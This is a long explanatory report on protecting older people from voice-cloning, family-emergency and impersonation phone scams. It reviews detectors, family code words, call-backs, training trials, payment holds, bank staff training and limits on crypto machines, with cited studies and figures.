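Google has put a scam detector of this kind on some of its Pixel phones. It analyzes calls on the phone and skips those with people in the contact list. That exception protects privacy and reduces false alarms, but a spoofed call from a relative's number would go unchecked.

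A simpler approach is to detect a risky combination of events. In 2025 Google began testing a warning in Britain for people who open a banking app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller. The phone displays a message that this is a common scam, gives them the option to end the call, and makes them wait before continuing. Hardly any legitimate calls require this combination, so false alarms should be rare. The warning suits the "safe account" scam, but it would not have helped in Martinez, where the couple paid in cash at shop counters.

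Whether people act on warnings is a separate question. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* tested spoken warnings before simulated scam calls with 72 people, half of them legally blind. Some heard a short warning, some a longer one that explained the context, and some none. The researchers concluded that people do heed such warnings, but a scam from an unknown company is much easier to doubt than a daughter's voice. Spoken warnings are still a good idea for older people, many of whom can't read a screen while holding the phone to their ear.

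### Privacy, landlines and ignored warnings

Barrington and colleagues say that checking voices in real time raises serious privacy concerns. These depend largely on where the checking happens. If a phone company does it, police or advertisers may eventually want access to the conversations. If the handset does it and keeps nothing, the conversation never leaves the phone, but the person at the other end still hasn't agreed to the check. Several US states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to consent to being recorded, but it is less clear how these laws treat software that listens without recording.

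The private option also reaches fewer older people. It needs a recent smartphone, often of one particular brand, so landline customers would depend on the phone company to detect cloned voices. Detection would be fast enough. Neural Defend reports that its larger model takes 118 milliseconds to classify a clip, although it measured that on its own hardware. A reasonable compromise would be to let landline customers opt in, perhaps only for calls from unfamiliar numbers.

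People learn to ignore warnings after frequent false alarms. A less discussed danger is that someone whose phone normally warns them about scams may assume a call is safe when no warning appears, even though a detector for cloned voices won't flag a human impersonator.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the listener is told to do. A warning such as "This voice may be fake" leaves her to judge the voice, which people did badly in the experiments, and could lead a grandmother to hang up on a real emergency. If the warning is instead "Hang up and call your grandson on his usual number," a false alarm delays her by a minute, and a correct one lets her discover the fraud before she pays.

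## Do family code words and scam training protect older people?

A code word protects only against callers posing as relatives, and only if the victim remembers to ask for it. The reasoning behind code words is good, but the organisations that recommend them don't cite any trials. Scam training has better evidence. Randomised trials show that warnings and short lessons make people less likely to fall for a scam, but the effects are modest and can vanish within months unless somebody repeats the lesson. Hanging up and calling back is the most useful habit to teach, because it also exposes fake banks and fake officials.

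### Testing what the caller knows

A good voice clone will often fool a grandmother who relies on recognizing her grandson's voice. Asking for a word that the family agreed on in private tests what the caller knows instead. No recording of the grandson should contain the word, so a better voice model doesn't help a criminal learn it. The check also works against a human impersonator, so she doesn't have to work out whether the voice is cloned.

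A rough calculation shows how much stronger a code word is than judging the voice by ear. Suppose half of all urgent calls asking for money in a grandson's voice are genuine. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, listeners accepted 67% of real voices and 39% of clones as real. A grandmother with the same accuracy who decided the voice was real would be right 63% of the time, not much better than the 50% she started with. Now suppose a real grandson remembers the code word 90% of the time and an impostor guesses it 1% of the time. A caller who gives the right word is then genuine 99% of the time, and a caller who doesn't is a scammer 91% of the time.

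The rates for the code word are guesses. Even if impostors got it right one time in ten, a correct answer would still mean a genuine caller 90% of the time. Real grandsons who forgot the word account for 9% of wrong answers, so a wrong answer is a reason to call the grandson directly rather than ignore the request for help.

### Word, shared memory or call-back

A question about a shared memory needs no preparation, so it can help a family that has never talked about scams. It is less reliable when the answer is online. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) reports that the FTC's November 2026 alert on grandchild scams warns that criminals collect family details from social media, including where relatives live. A question about something embarrassing that nobody posted is therefore better than one about a pet's name or last summer's holiday.

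The wording matters too, because a grandmother who asks "Is that Michael?" tells the caller whom to impersonate. In interviews for *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, older people in Hong Kong described "guess who I am" calls. In one, the caller kept saying "uncle, uncle" and would not give a name, because he wanted the victim to supply it. Another interviewee's rule was to hang up.

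For a call-back, the victim has to phone the relative on a number they already have, not one the caller gives them. To pass this check, a criminal would need control of the relative's phone, which is much harder to get than a voice clip. An FTC (2023) leaflet advises calling another family member if the relative doesn't pick up.

That second call can work even when the victim suspects nothing. AARP recounts that Gary Schildhorn, the Pennsylvania attorney whose supposed son needed bail in 2020, called his daughter-in-law only to pass on the bad news and asked her to alert his son's office. Soon his son appeared on a video call and told him it was a scam. Schildhorn never tested the caller, but he did tell someone else, which is what scammers try to prevent when they demand secrecy.

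An incoming video call is weaker proof of identity now than it was in 2020, because criminals can fake video too. Arshad describes a finance worker in Hong Kong who in 2024 suspected phishing but dropped his doubts when he saw colleagues he recognised on a video call. All of them were fakes, and he paid HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). A call to a colleague's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud.

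| Check | Preparation | What an impostor would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code word | Family agrees on it in advance | The word | Victim forgets it or doesn't ask |
| Shared memory | None | The answer, which may be online | Vague answers can sound right |
| Call-back to a relative | A number the victim already has | Control of the relative's phone | Relative may not answer |
| Call-back to a bank | The number on the card | Control of the bank's phone line | Victim may use a number the caller supplied |

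### Where the advice comes from

Starling Bank, a British app-based bank, launched a campaign for "safe phrases" on 18 September 2024 with UK government support. The actor James Nesbitt let the bank clone his voice to show how easy cloning was. Starling Bank's *AI voice cloning scams could catch millions out* (2024) advises people to agree on a phrase with close friends and family and never to share it digitally.

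In December 2024, the FBI followed with *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, which recommends a secret word or phrase to verify a relative's identity. It also tells people to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, which is much weaker advice because listeners do badly at recognising cloned voices in experiments. For calls that claim to be from a bank or other organisation, it recommends hanging up, looking up the organisation's number and ringing it.

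The FTC puts more weight on calling back than on a safe word. According to CyberSec24, the FTC's 2026 alert tells families to check through a separate contact and not to trust a voice or video by itself. CyberSec24's article also mentions a safe word, but that is the website's own suggestion.

Neither the FBI nor Starling cites a trial comparing families that agreed on a code word with families that did not. Starling commissioned a survey of 3,010 UK adults, but the published results mostly concern awareness and don't include how many families already had a code phrase. Of the adults surveyed, 46% had never heard of voice-cloning scams, and 30% said they would confidently know what to look out for. About 8% said they would send whatever the caller needed even if the call seemed strange.

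The headline figure is that 28% of adults thought a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year, but respondents can't tell whether a voice is cloned. Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases*, the campaign's own web page, reports this figure but also says voice cloning "isn't an issue our customers have reported". Both statements may be true, because most people who hang up on a scammer don't tell their bank, and many of the 28% probably heard a human.

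### How a code word fails

The most obvious way a code word fails is that nobody remembers it. A family may agree on one and not need it for years, if ever. An unusual word used for nothing else is safer but easier to forget. Someone who lives alone can reasonably keep it on a card by the phone, since the scammer is normally hundreds of miles away.

The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* notes that a safe phrase can also be compromised. The risk grows as more relatives learn it, and a family should replace the phrase once anyone has said it to a suspicious caller.

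Failing to ask for the code word is probably a bigger problem than forgetting it. Experiments reviewed in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* found that time limits in fraudulent messages made college students more likely to respond. Deborah Del Mastro was under more pressure than those students, because she believed that a cartel was holding her daughter and the caller ordered her not to speak. Eva Velasquez, who runs the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US charity that helps victims, told the newspaper columnist Jessica Roy in *Signs a relative may be caught in a scam* that secrecy and urgency are the two main tactics. Together they push people into a "fight or flight" state, in which they make decisions they otherwise wouldn't.

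A family can't remove the fear that a scam call causes, but it can practise asking for the code word until asking is automatic. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of families have a word, half of the victims in those families ask for it, and four in five of those who ask refuse to accept the caller's excuse for not knowing it. The word would then stop 12% of scams. If every victim with a word asked for it, the figure would double to 24%, the same gain as persuading twice as many families to choose a word. Campaigns mostly encourage people to choose a word, but one that nobody practises may never come up in a real call.

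A code word can also fail if the older person accepts an excuse for not knowing it. A frightened grandson might plausibly say that he can't think straight or has hit his head. Families need a rule that no excuse counts and that the older person then calls the grandson's own number. If the caller was really the grandson, the check delays him by a few minutes.

A family code word is harder to use when the caller poses as someone who wouldn't know it. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* notes that scammers may add a fake lawyer, police officer or doctor, and the call centres in the Massachusetts case worked this way. The victim has to ask for the word while the supposed grandchild is on the line, or insist on speaking to him again.

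Fake kidnappings are even harder to detect by asking a question, because a real kidnapper might also refuse to let the daughter answer. Calling the daughter's own phone is a much better test, and someone other than the person on the line can do it, as Del Mastro's husband could have. A family can agree in advance that whoever isn't on the phone will call the missing person, then their workplace, then the police.

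That plan fails for people who live alone because nobody else is there to make the call. They would have to hang up to make it themselves, and the caller may have told them that hanging up will get someone killed. A neighbour or relative who has agreed to take a call at any hour may help them more than a secret word.

Relatives and friends can also notice when someone is being scammed. Velasquez says that a normally chatty person who turns quiet or nervous, or who says "I can't tell you about it", may be waiting for someone to ask what is wrong. This applies more to long-running romance and investment frauds, which cost older people far more, than to scams that are over in an afternoon.

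Memory loss makes every version of the check less reliable. In Alzheimer's disease, people usually lose recent learning before old memories, so they may remember the answer to a question about a childhood home for longer than a code word agreed last year. But they still have to notice that something is suspicious and decide to ask. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* reports an experiment in which researchers sent participants simulated scam emails without telling them beforehand. Age, lower cognition and a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's added to one another's effect on vulnerability.

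A family password does nothing against a caller who claims to be from a bank, the police or a government agency. In July 2026 the FBI updated a warning about criminals who pose as its own complaint staff and use AI-generated videos and imitation websites to target people who have already lost money. These websites also complicate the FBI's earlier advice to look up an organisation's number, since a hurried search might lead to a fake one. The number printed on a bank card is safer. In Britain people can also dial 159 to reach their bank.

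Tech-support and government impersonation scams made up about 19% of older Americans' reported losses in 2025, and a family code word could have prevented almost none of those losses.

### A fake agency phones 644 older people

The best evidence on how older people respond to a fake official comes from *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023). The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and used it to contact 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was almost 86. The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing and had not been told about the test in advance. Letters and emails warned them of unusual activity on a file that affected their Social Security and Medicare benefits. A live agent then made up to two calls to each person.

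Of the 644 people contacted, 441 never answered or called in. Of the 203 who spoke to an agent, 97 were sceptical and gave no information. The other 106, who were 16% of everyone contacted and 52% of those who spoke to an agent, went along without scepticism, confirmed details or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

The 52% includes everyone who merely raised no doubts, and a person can be polite to a caller without being about to lose money. About 12% of the 644 shared personal information, and close to 5% (about 15% of those who spoke to an agent) gave the four digits. But the agency didn't exist, and a criminal who posed as the real Social Security Administration would presumably succeed more often.

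Dementia explains only part of the result. Of the 19 people with dementia who spoke to an agent, 15 (79%) went along, as did 91 of the 184 without dementia (49%). Training could most plausibly help the people without dementia, who are also the much larger group.

Twelve of the 17 people who rang the number in the letter or email complied, compared with half of those who answered a call. Ringing a number that a stranger supplies reaches that stranger, so it isn't a real check even though it looks like one. This is the clearest argument for teaching people to use a number they already have, although the sample is tiny and those who rang in may already have been more trusting.

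People who went along were less aware of scams, averaging 2.55 on a seven-point scale where higher scores mean lower awareness, compared with 2.25 among the sceptics. They also scored lower on financial literacy, at 73% against 80%. The study didn't test any training, so it can't show whether training would have changed the outcome.

The evidence is mixed on whether loneliness makes people more susceptible to scams. One study listed by the FINRA Foundation, the charitable arm of the US brokerage industry's regulator, linked a higher risk of losing money to loneliness, not having heard of the scam and thinking the organisation seemed "official". In *Simulating Well-Being and Literacy Interventions to Reduce Elder Scam Susceptibility*, DeLiema and Sur (2022) used data from the same Chicago cohort to simulate improving people's well-being and literacy over seven years. Raising well-being scores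 reduced susceptibility more than raising literacy did, and even a 10% rise made a significant difference. But Yu and colleagues found practically identical well-being and loneliness scores among those who went along with the calls and those who didn't. DeLiema and Sur assumed that well-being affects susceptibility and calculated how much, while Yu and colleagues tested behaviour directly. The phone calls therefore deserve somewhat more weight, though they tested people only once and in small groups.

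Experiments like this raise ethical problems. The researchers didn't ask for separate consent, since that would have ruined the test, and planned to explain the deception in meetings afterwards. The pandemic disrupted them, so some very old people may have believed for a long time that someone had tampered with their pension records.

### How fast a short lesson fades

*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) describes an online experiment with 1,976 American adults. A third watched a three-minute video about five persuasion techniques, such as false urgency and promises of huge returns. Another third read the same material, and the rest got no lesson. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers, adapted from real ones, and one legitimate offer.

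The lesson worked very well for the first few minutes. Average willingness to invest in the frauds was 5.4 in the group with no lesson, 3.2 after the video and 3.0 after the text. Willingness to make the legitimate investment fell much less, from 5.1 to 4.8 and 4.5. People had become better at telling the offers apart, not just warier of everything. A scam lesson for grandparents should have the same aim, since some calls about a grandson's car crash are real.

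Six months later the effect had gone. The scores for the frauds were 5.8 with no lesson, 5.7 after the video and 5.6 after the text, and these differences could have been due to chance. The researchers had also picked half of the people who got a lesson to receive a reminder after three months, in whichever form they hadn't yet seen. That group scored 5.2. Three months after the reminder, the benefit was about half a point, roughly a quarter of the immediate effect. When Burke and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2022, they stated in the abstract that a reminder was needed.

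Even the reminded group was more willing to invest in the frauds than in the legitimate offers, which scored 4.6. Fraudsters can promise anything, which limits what a three-minute video can do.

The lessons did least for the third of participants with the lowest scores on cognitive tests, who may need them most. The reminder had no detectable effect on this group. Six months later, those who had only read the text were more trusting than people who had received no lesson, putting the chance of losing money on the frauds about six percentage points lower. This single subgroup result may be chance, but it is a good reason not to rely on leaflets. The study found no such harm from the video.

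It is hard to say how far these findings apply to family-emergency calls. The participants were 54 on average, and the frauds were investment offers, without the distress of a call that seems to come from a relative in trouble. A rule like "hang up and ring him" is much simpler than five persuasion techniques, so people might remember it for longer. But if the effect of a lesson on investment fraud disappears within six months, a family that discussed scams once in 2024 should probably not rely on remembering that conversation now.

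### Warning people who have already paid

Criminals return to people who have paid before, so past victims are a sensible group to warn. In a 2014 experiment by Scheibe and colleagues, older volunteers at an AARP call centre rang people who had previously fallen for telemarketing scams and warned them about one type of scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant phoned with a mock offer to help them apply for a federal grant for a $279 fee. The caller asked only whether they would accept a package with information and an invoice.

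People who had been warned were less likely to accept the package offered in a scam without hesitation, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*. A warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals, but only at two weeks. A warning about a different scam still had an effect at four weeks, but mostly it turned confident acceptances into sceptical ones, so those people still agreed to take the package. A specific warning therefore seems to be stronger but shorter-lived, while a general one mainly raises doubts that may or may not stop a payment.

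The most convincing trial, *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), measured real behaviour. The researchers worked with the US Postal Inspection Service, the postal system's police force. When inspectors identify an address that scammers use to collect payments, they detain the envelopes and eventually send them back to the victims with a return-to-sender sticker and no explanation. The researchers used the return addresses to compile a list of 2,253 people who had recently tried to pay a mail scammer.

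In *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization*, DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned these addresses to receive a single letter, a mail campaign, or nothing beyond the returned envelope. The letter explained that the recipient had paid a scam and that more scams might follow. The campaign consisted of the same letter and five further "Fraud Fighter" mailings sent two weeks apart. Inspectors then checked newly detained mail for four months to see which return addresses reappeared.

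The full campaign cut the rate of repeat payments by five percentage points, or 22%. This implies that roughly 22% of households with no intervention paid again, compared with about 17% of those that got the campaign. The single letter cut the rate by 8.6%, or about two points, which is probably too small a difference to distinguish from chance in this trial.

A five-point reduction means that the campaign stopped one household in 20 from paying again. At six mailings per household, that is 120 pieces of mail for each household protected, which would cost about $120 at a dollar each. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 9.5 points, so protecting one household could require sending the campaign to anywhere from about 11 to 200.

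*The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) reports a trial of letters about fake lotteries and prizes, mailed to people who had just sent money to one of these scams. Langton and DeLiema call for further research on whether the approach works for phone scams and for people who have never responded to a scam. They suggest that a campaign may work best through the same channel as the fraud, which for family-emergency scams would mean a phone call.

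### Quiz scores and lost money

Most studies of scam training don't count losses. Burke and colleagues measured stated willingness to invest and gave a five-question knowledge test. A reminder raised the share who got every question right from 43% to about 52%, but those people had no money at stake. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with small businesses in Nigeria in which timely lessons improved knowledge and increased trust in digital financial services. Those results don't show that fewer owners would pay an impostor.

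Mock calls come closer to real fraud because people don't know they are in an experiment, but the calls end before anyone pays. The postal trial came closest because the people who responded had mailed real payments. However, it covered only the mail that inspectors detained, so someone who stopped answering scam letters and started answering scam calls would have counted as a success.

The main reason for using substitutes is that losses are rare. A common rule of thumb for the number of households a trial needs in each group is

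*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average share of households that lose money across the two groups and *d* is the difference that the researchers want to be able to detect. Suppose one older household in 1,000 loses money to a fake relative each year, and a code word halves that. Then *p* is 0.00075, *d* is 0.0005 and *n* is about 48,000. A one-year trial would need nearly 100,000 households, and it would have to find out about losses that many victims never mention to anyone.

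The postal researchers avoided this problem by recruiting people with a high risk of paying again. With rates of 22% and 17%, the same formula gives a sample of only about 1,000 households per group, somewhat more than they had if they split the addresses evenly. A trial of code words could similarly recruit families who have recently had a scam call, or it could place mock calls, as Yu and colleagues did, and count how many people ask for the word.

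### Does the advice blame the victim?

One objection to code words and training is that telling people to protect themselves implies that those who lost money were careless. AARP's *Fraud Narrative* (2024) argues that the public shames victims for "falling for it" when it should blame the criminals. AARP hopes that kinder language will lead more victims to report fraud and more prosecutors to take cases. Someone who expects to be mocked is also less likely to call a daughter during a scam and say that something feels wrong.

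The more serious version of the objection is that awareness campaigns can shift responsibility onto customers. A bank or a cloning company can run a campaign far more cheaply than it can redesign its product, and can later point to the campaign when a customer loses money. Starling had an interest in customers making fewer mistaken transfers. A review of scam-prevention messaging for the FTC describes background measures, such as fraud-detection algorithms and the interception of scam messages, as "critically important" and calls for more public research on them.

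The advice costs almost nothing, families can adopt it right away, and it doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. A call-back works equally well whichever tool the criminal uses, unlike a consent check or a watermark. Many older people would lose money if they had to wait for regulators and phone companies to act first.

The objection is right that institutions might use the advice against victims, but that isn't a reason to withhold it. Recommending a door lock doesn't excuse burglars, though an insurer might refuse to pay when the door was open. Institutions shouldn't deny victims help for failing to follow the advice. Denying help would be especially unfair here, because about half of the people without dementia who spoke to a fake agent raised no effective resistance, and the caller's method is to stop the victim from thinking.

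The wording of the advice may also matter. The postal campaign asked recent victims to become "fraud fighters" who resist and report scams. Langton and DeLiema recommend the same tone to social workers, advising them to be firm about the risk, explain how persuasive scammers are, and avoid blaming language. The trial can't separate the effect of tone from that of repetition because the campaign used both.

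Code words and scam training rely on the older person to remember and use them. More training is unlikely to help someone with dementia who can't remember the code word or why they should hang up. A relative who can see their account, or a bank that questions unusual payments, might help.

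## Does slowing or questioning a payment prevent the loss?

Slowing or questioning a payment can prevent the loss, mainly when someone who can stop the payment also suspects fraud. In a 2018 pilot at American banks and credit unions, staff who took an online fraud course saved customers about twelve times as much money per person as staff who didn't. In states that let investment firms pause suspicious withdrawals, reports of financial exploitation of older people fell by about 15%. Both studies had a comparison group, which is unusual in this field, but they measured only what banks and investment firms did. A caller posing as a relative often asks for gift cards, a cash transfer or an envelope for a courier, which few people are in a position to question.

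### The forms of friction

Each form of payment friction acts at a different moment and depends on something different.

| Form | When it acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen warning | Before the customer confirms a transfer | The customer reading it and doubting the caller |
| Payee-name check | When the customer enters the account details | A mismatch that the caller can't excuse |
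| Customer's own limit | When a payment exceeds it | A delay before the customer can raise it |
| Questions from staff | At the counter or on the phone | Staff who notice a cover story |
| Call to a trusted contact | Once the firm is suspicious | A contact who answers and isn't the thief |
| Hold | Between the order and the payment | Legal power and a reason for suspicion |
| Police restriction order | After other attempts to persuade the victim | Police who know about the scam in time |

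Warnings are the cheapest way to slow or question a payment, but like voice detectors they are less useful because scams are rare. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the UK's payments regulator, counts about 35,000 scam payments a month on Faster Payments, the British system for near-instant bank transfers. The system carries more than 400 million payments a month, so roughly one in 12,000 is a scam. If a bank's software caught 80% of the scams and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest payments, only about one flagged payment in 150 would be a scam, and customers would soon learn to tap through the warnings.

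Checking only large payments doesn't solve this. Almost half a million scam payments in 2025 totalled £460.9 million, an average of about £1,000, and many legitimate payments are larger than that.

The caller may also still be on the line and can tell the victim to ignore a warning. Participants in the experiments with simulated scam calls took notice of warnings, but none of them believed that a grandson was in jail. A question such as "Is someone on the phone telling you to make this payment?" is probably better than a general notice about fraud, because it describes the victim's situation and requires an answer. Banks have another reason to show warnings, because customers are expected to pay attention to them under the UK refund rule.

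A payee-name check, which British banks call Confirmation of Payee, compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account before any money moves. It works well against the "safe account" scam, because the account supposedly belongs to the customer but is in someone else's name. It does less against a fake lawyer collecting bail, because the victim doesn't know the lawyer and types whatever name the caller gives, which can match the name on the account.

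The largest British banks introduced the name check in 2020, and UK consumers still lost £460 million to APP fraud in 2023. A lot of fraud therefore gets past the check, although losses might have been higher without it. The check covers only transfers between bank accounts, so criminals can still ask for cash or gift cards.

Limits that customers set themselves apply to every payment, so banks don't have to tell scams from honest payments. Singapore's main banks, for example, let customers lock part of their savings so that nobody can transfer it online. Customers set these limits before any caller pressures them. How long a limit takes to undo matters most. If a customer can raise it in the banking app in a minute, a caller can ask them to do so. A limit that takes a day to raise would outlast most family-emergency scams.

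### How long does a hold need to last?

Since 30 October 2024, UK payment firms have been able to delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate. Normally they must deliver a transfer by the end of the next business day. The firm must tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, and cover any resulting interest or charges.

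American holds can last much longer, but who may impose one depends on the state and the type of firm. Gunther, who runs AARP's BankSafe programme for financial firms, told Congress that 43 states have laws allowing holds in the securities industry and 26 have laws that cover banks (*Safeguarding Main Street*, 2026). A national rule from FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, lets brokers hold a payment for up to 55 business days in total if they report the case to a state authority or a court. Mutual funds may get a similar power. By mid-July 2026 the House of Representatives had voted 414 to 2 for a bill that would let them hold a withdrawal for up to 15 days, but the Senate had not yet acted (InvestmentNews, *How advisors build guardrails against elder financial exploitation*, 2026).

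The right length for a payment delay depends on how long the victim will keep believing the story. One day is usually plenty for a family-emergency scam, but the victim of a fake trading platform may still believe in it after 15 days and be angry with the bank.

### What happened when states allowed holds

The best evidence on holds comes from *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022). In 2016 an association of state securities regulators approved a model law that let brokers and investment advisers delay a suspicious withdrawal from an older client's account, usually for 15 to 25 days, and discuss their suspicions with a trusted contact the client had named in advance. The law didn't require anyone to use these powers or reward them for doing so. By the end of 2020, 30 states had adopted similar laws, at different times.

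The staggered timing creates a natural experiment. The researchers compared how cases changed in states that had just adopted the law with how they changed over the same months in the others. In simplified form, their equation is

cases in a county in a month = county effect + month effect + *β* × *POST* + controls

*POST* is 1 once the law is in force in that county's state and 0 otherwise. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between places such as Miami and rural Montana. The month effect accounts for national trends, such as the rise in reported cases. After these adjustments, *β* is the estimated effect of the law.

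Cases fell by an estimated 0.186 per county per month, about 14% of the average of 1.3. The drop was 9% of the average in the first year and 23% in the second, consistent with firms needing time to train staff and ask clients for contacts. The published version rounds the overall effect to 15%, according to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*. The study found no rise in customer complaints or regulatory action against advisers, and so no sign that they abused the new powers.

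The "cases" are reports of suspicious activity that financial firms send to the US Treasury. Firms must report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more whether or not it went through, so a $20,000 withdrawal that an adviser blocked still counts as a case. Blocking such withdrawals therefore cannot explain the fall in cases. Perhaps some thieves never tried, or advisers stepped in before the sums reached $5,000. Or perhaps a quick call to the trusted contact cleared up the suspicion and nobody filed a report, in which case the law reduced the number of reports without reducing theft.

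Police records are evidence against that last explanation. Financial crimes against people over 65 in which the victim lost money also fell after states adopted the law, and those with larger losses fell more.

It is less clear how much of this applies to phone scams. In a sample of elder-exploitation cases that Carlin and colleagues cite, strangers were suspects in 51% and family members in 36%. A nephew who controls his aunt's account may well be deterred when he learns that her adviser can call her daughter, but a caller abroad working through a list of phone numbers is unlikely to know which states have the law. About a quarter of the reports came from money-transfer companies and similar firms, which rarely employ brokers or advisers. Rice Business reports that cases involving credit cards fell too, although an investment adviser can't usually see or hold a card payment. Deterrence might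 explain that, but so might another change in the same states.

Firms that can hold money seldom need to. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that advisers resolve nine in ten cases by reaching the trusted contact, and use a hold only as a last resort. Minnesota's Department of Commerce, which decides on holds there, opened 286 cases in 2022 and imposed a hold in a quarter of them, protecting $2.9 million. More than two-thirds of those cases involved strangers, so the power does apply to scams, but there was no comparison group to show how much of the money would otherwise have been lost.

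In family-emergency scams, the trusted contact deserves more attention than the hold. By calling the contact, the firm can check the story when the victim is too frightened to do so. The contact may even be the relative who the scammer claims is in jail. Since 2018, FINRA has required brokers to ask each client for a contact, but the client can decline. The contact can also be the thief, which is one reason the law lets advisers choose not to call.

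### What trained staff notice

DeLiema and Kolluri (2025) point out in *New Interventions for Older Adult Victim-Survivors of Financial Fraud* that there is very little research on what protects older people from fraud, so the BankSafe pilot is an important source of evidence. AARP designed the training, an online course that teaches bank and credit-union staff about warning signs and how to step in. Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology compared trained and untrained staff over six months. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) gives the results for more than 1,800 employees at nearly 500 branches in 11 states.

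| Over six months | Trained staff | Untrained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved, total | $900,915 | $54,384 |
| Money saved per employee | $865 | $70 |
| Improvement in knowledge score | 133% | 33% |

Dividing the totals by the averages suggests there were about 1,040 trained employees and 780 untrained ones. The claim that trained staff saved 16 times as much, which Gunther repeated to Congress, doesn't account for this difference in group size. The fairer figure is 12 times as much per employee.

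That ratio is still probably too high. Trained staff reported more than four times as many suspected cases, and some of the gap may come from trained staff recording incidents that other tellers handled and forgot. The totals are also small enough that a few large cases could dominate them. One blocked transfer of $250,000 would be more than a quarter of everything the trained group saved. AARP made the course, and Gunther helped write the study. Gunther described it to Congress as a "random control study" of nearly 200 institutions, but Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* counts 82. If managers chose who took the course, they may have picked their most motivated tellers.

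Even so, the training probably works, because the mechanism is plausible and a twelvefold difference could shrink a great deal and still be large. Gunther's estimate that BankSafe has saved consumers over $560 million calls for more caution. AARP calculates these estimates from self-reported account data and the loss-prevention figures in the 2019 study, so a bias in that study would carry over into the total.

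One case shows what staff can do when a criminal has coached the customer. KFF Health News' *Banks Are Becoming Bulwarks Against Scams for Vulnerable Seniors* describes a 76-year-old widow in Rhode Island. A caller told her he was investigating her for drug trafficking and money laundering. He instructed her to move about $250,000 out of her Fidelity account and say that the family was buying real estate. The adviser said Fidelity couldn't approve the transaction without more information about the property. The caller then sent her to her local bank for $70,000 in cash. The teller said the bank didn't give out that much and quietly messaged the manager, who had known the woman for years and took her into an office to talk.

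A customer can rehearse an answer to "Is anybody pressuring you?" much more easily than they can invent the address of a house they claim to be buying. Asking for details that can be checked also avoids accusing honest customers, since anyone who really is buying a house has them.

More recently the same bank missed a case in which an older customer withdrew $9,000 for a kitchen renovation and the money went to a scammer. Nobody saw anything odd, since the sum was ordinary and bank staff hear that story all the time. Gunther says that trained front-line staff prevent the loss in about half the cases where they step in, a figure that excludes cases where nobody does.

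### Cash, gift cards, wires and crypto machines

A family-emergency scammer can choose the payment route, and most of the routes bypass the people with BankSafe training.

| Route | Who can still ask a question | When the money is usually gone |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | The sending bank | When the receiving account empties |
| Money-transfer counter | The clerk, the transfer company | When someone collects the cash |
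| Gift card | Shop staff | When the victim reads out the code |
| Crypto machine | The machine's operator | Within minutes |
| Cash or gold by courier | The bank, at the withdrawal | When the courier drives off |

**Crypto machines** look like cash machines, but they take banknotes and send cryptocurrency to a digital address, which in a scam belongs to the criminal. The FBI received 13,460 complaints involving these machines in 2025, and reported losses rose 58% in a year to $389 million. People over 60 filed 6,188 of the complaints and reported $257 million of the losses. Their average loss was about $41,600, compared with about $16,100 for younger people who gave their age.

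Some states limit how much each customer can put into a machine. California capped deposits at $1,000 a day in January 2024. At that rate, an older victim would need six weeks to pay in the average loss, which gives a relative or a bank time to notice. A cap would do less against a family-emergency scam, in which the caller may want only a few thousand dollars and can tell the victim to send the rest another way. AARP is also asking states to license the operators and require refunds, according to Gunther. Unlike a cap alone, required refunds would give operators a reason to question customers.

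The national total combines states with and without caps, so the 58% rise is not evidence that the caps have failed. The method Carlin and colleagues used to study hold laws would suit the caps well, since states adopted both at different times.

**Gift cards** were the most common way older people paid someone posing as a friend or relative. AARP found that shop employees had warned one in four people buying gift cards for a scammer. In general, when a third party steps in, more than half of potential victims avoid losing money. If the same is true of gift card purchases, shop staff currently stop about one scam purchase in eight, and could stop about half if they warned every such buyer. AARP used the same reasoning, rather than a trial in shops, to project that training could save tens of millions of dollars a year. Several states now require shops that sell gift cards to display a warning,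 train staff, use secure packaging and keep records.

Intervening is harder at money-transfer counters. Each of the four payments in the Martinez case was small enough to look like an ordinary remittance to a family in Mexico, and a clerk who questioned every such payment would insult many honest customers. The unusual sign was that one couple made several transfers within a few hours. A transfer company could notice this only if the couple used it more than once and it linked their payments.

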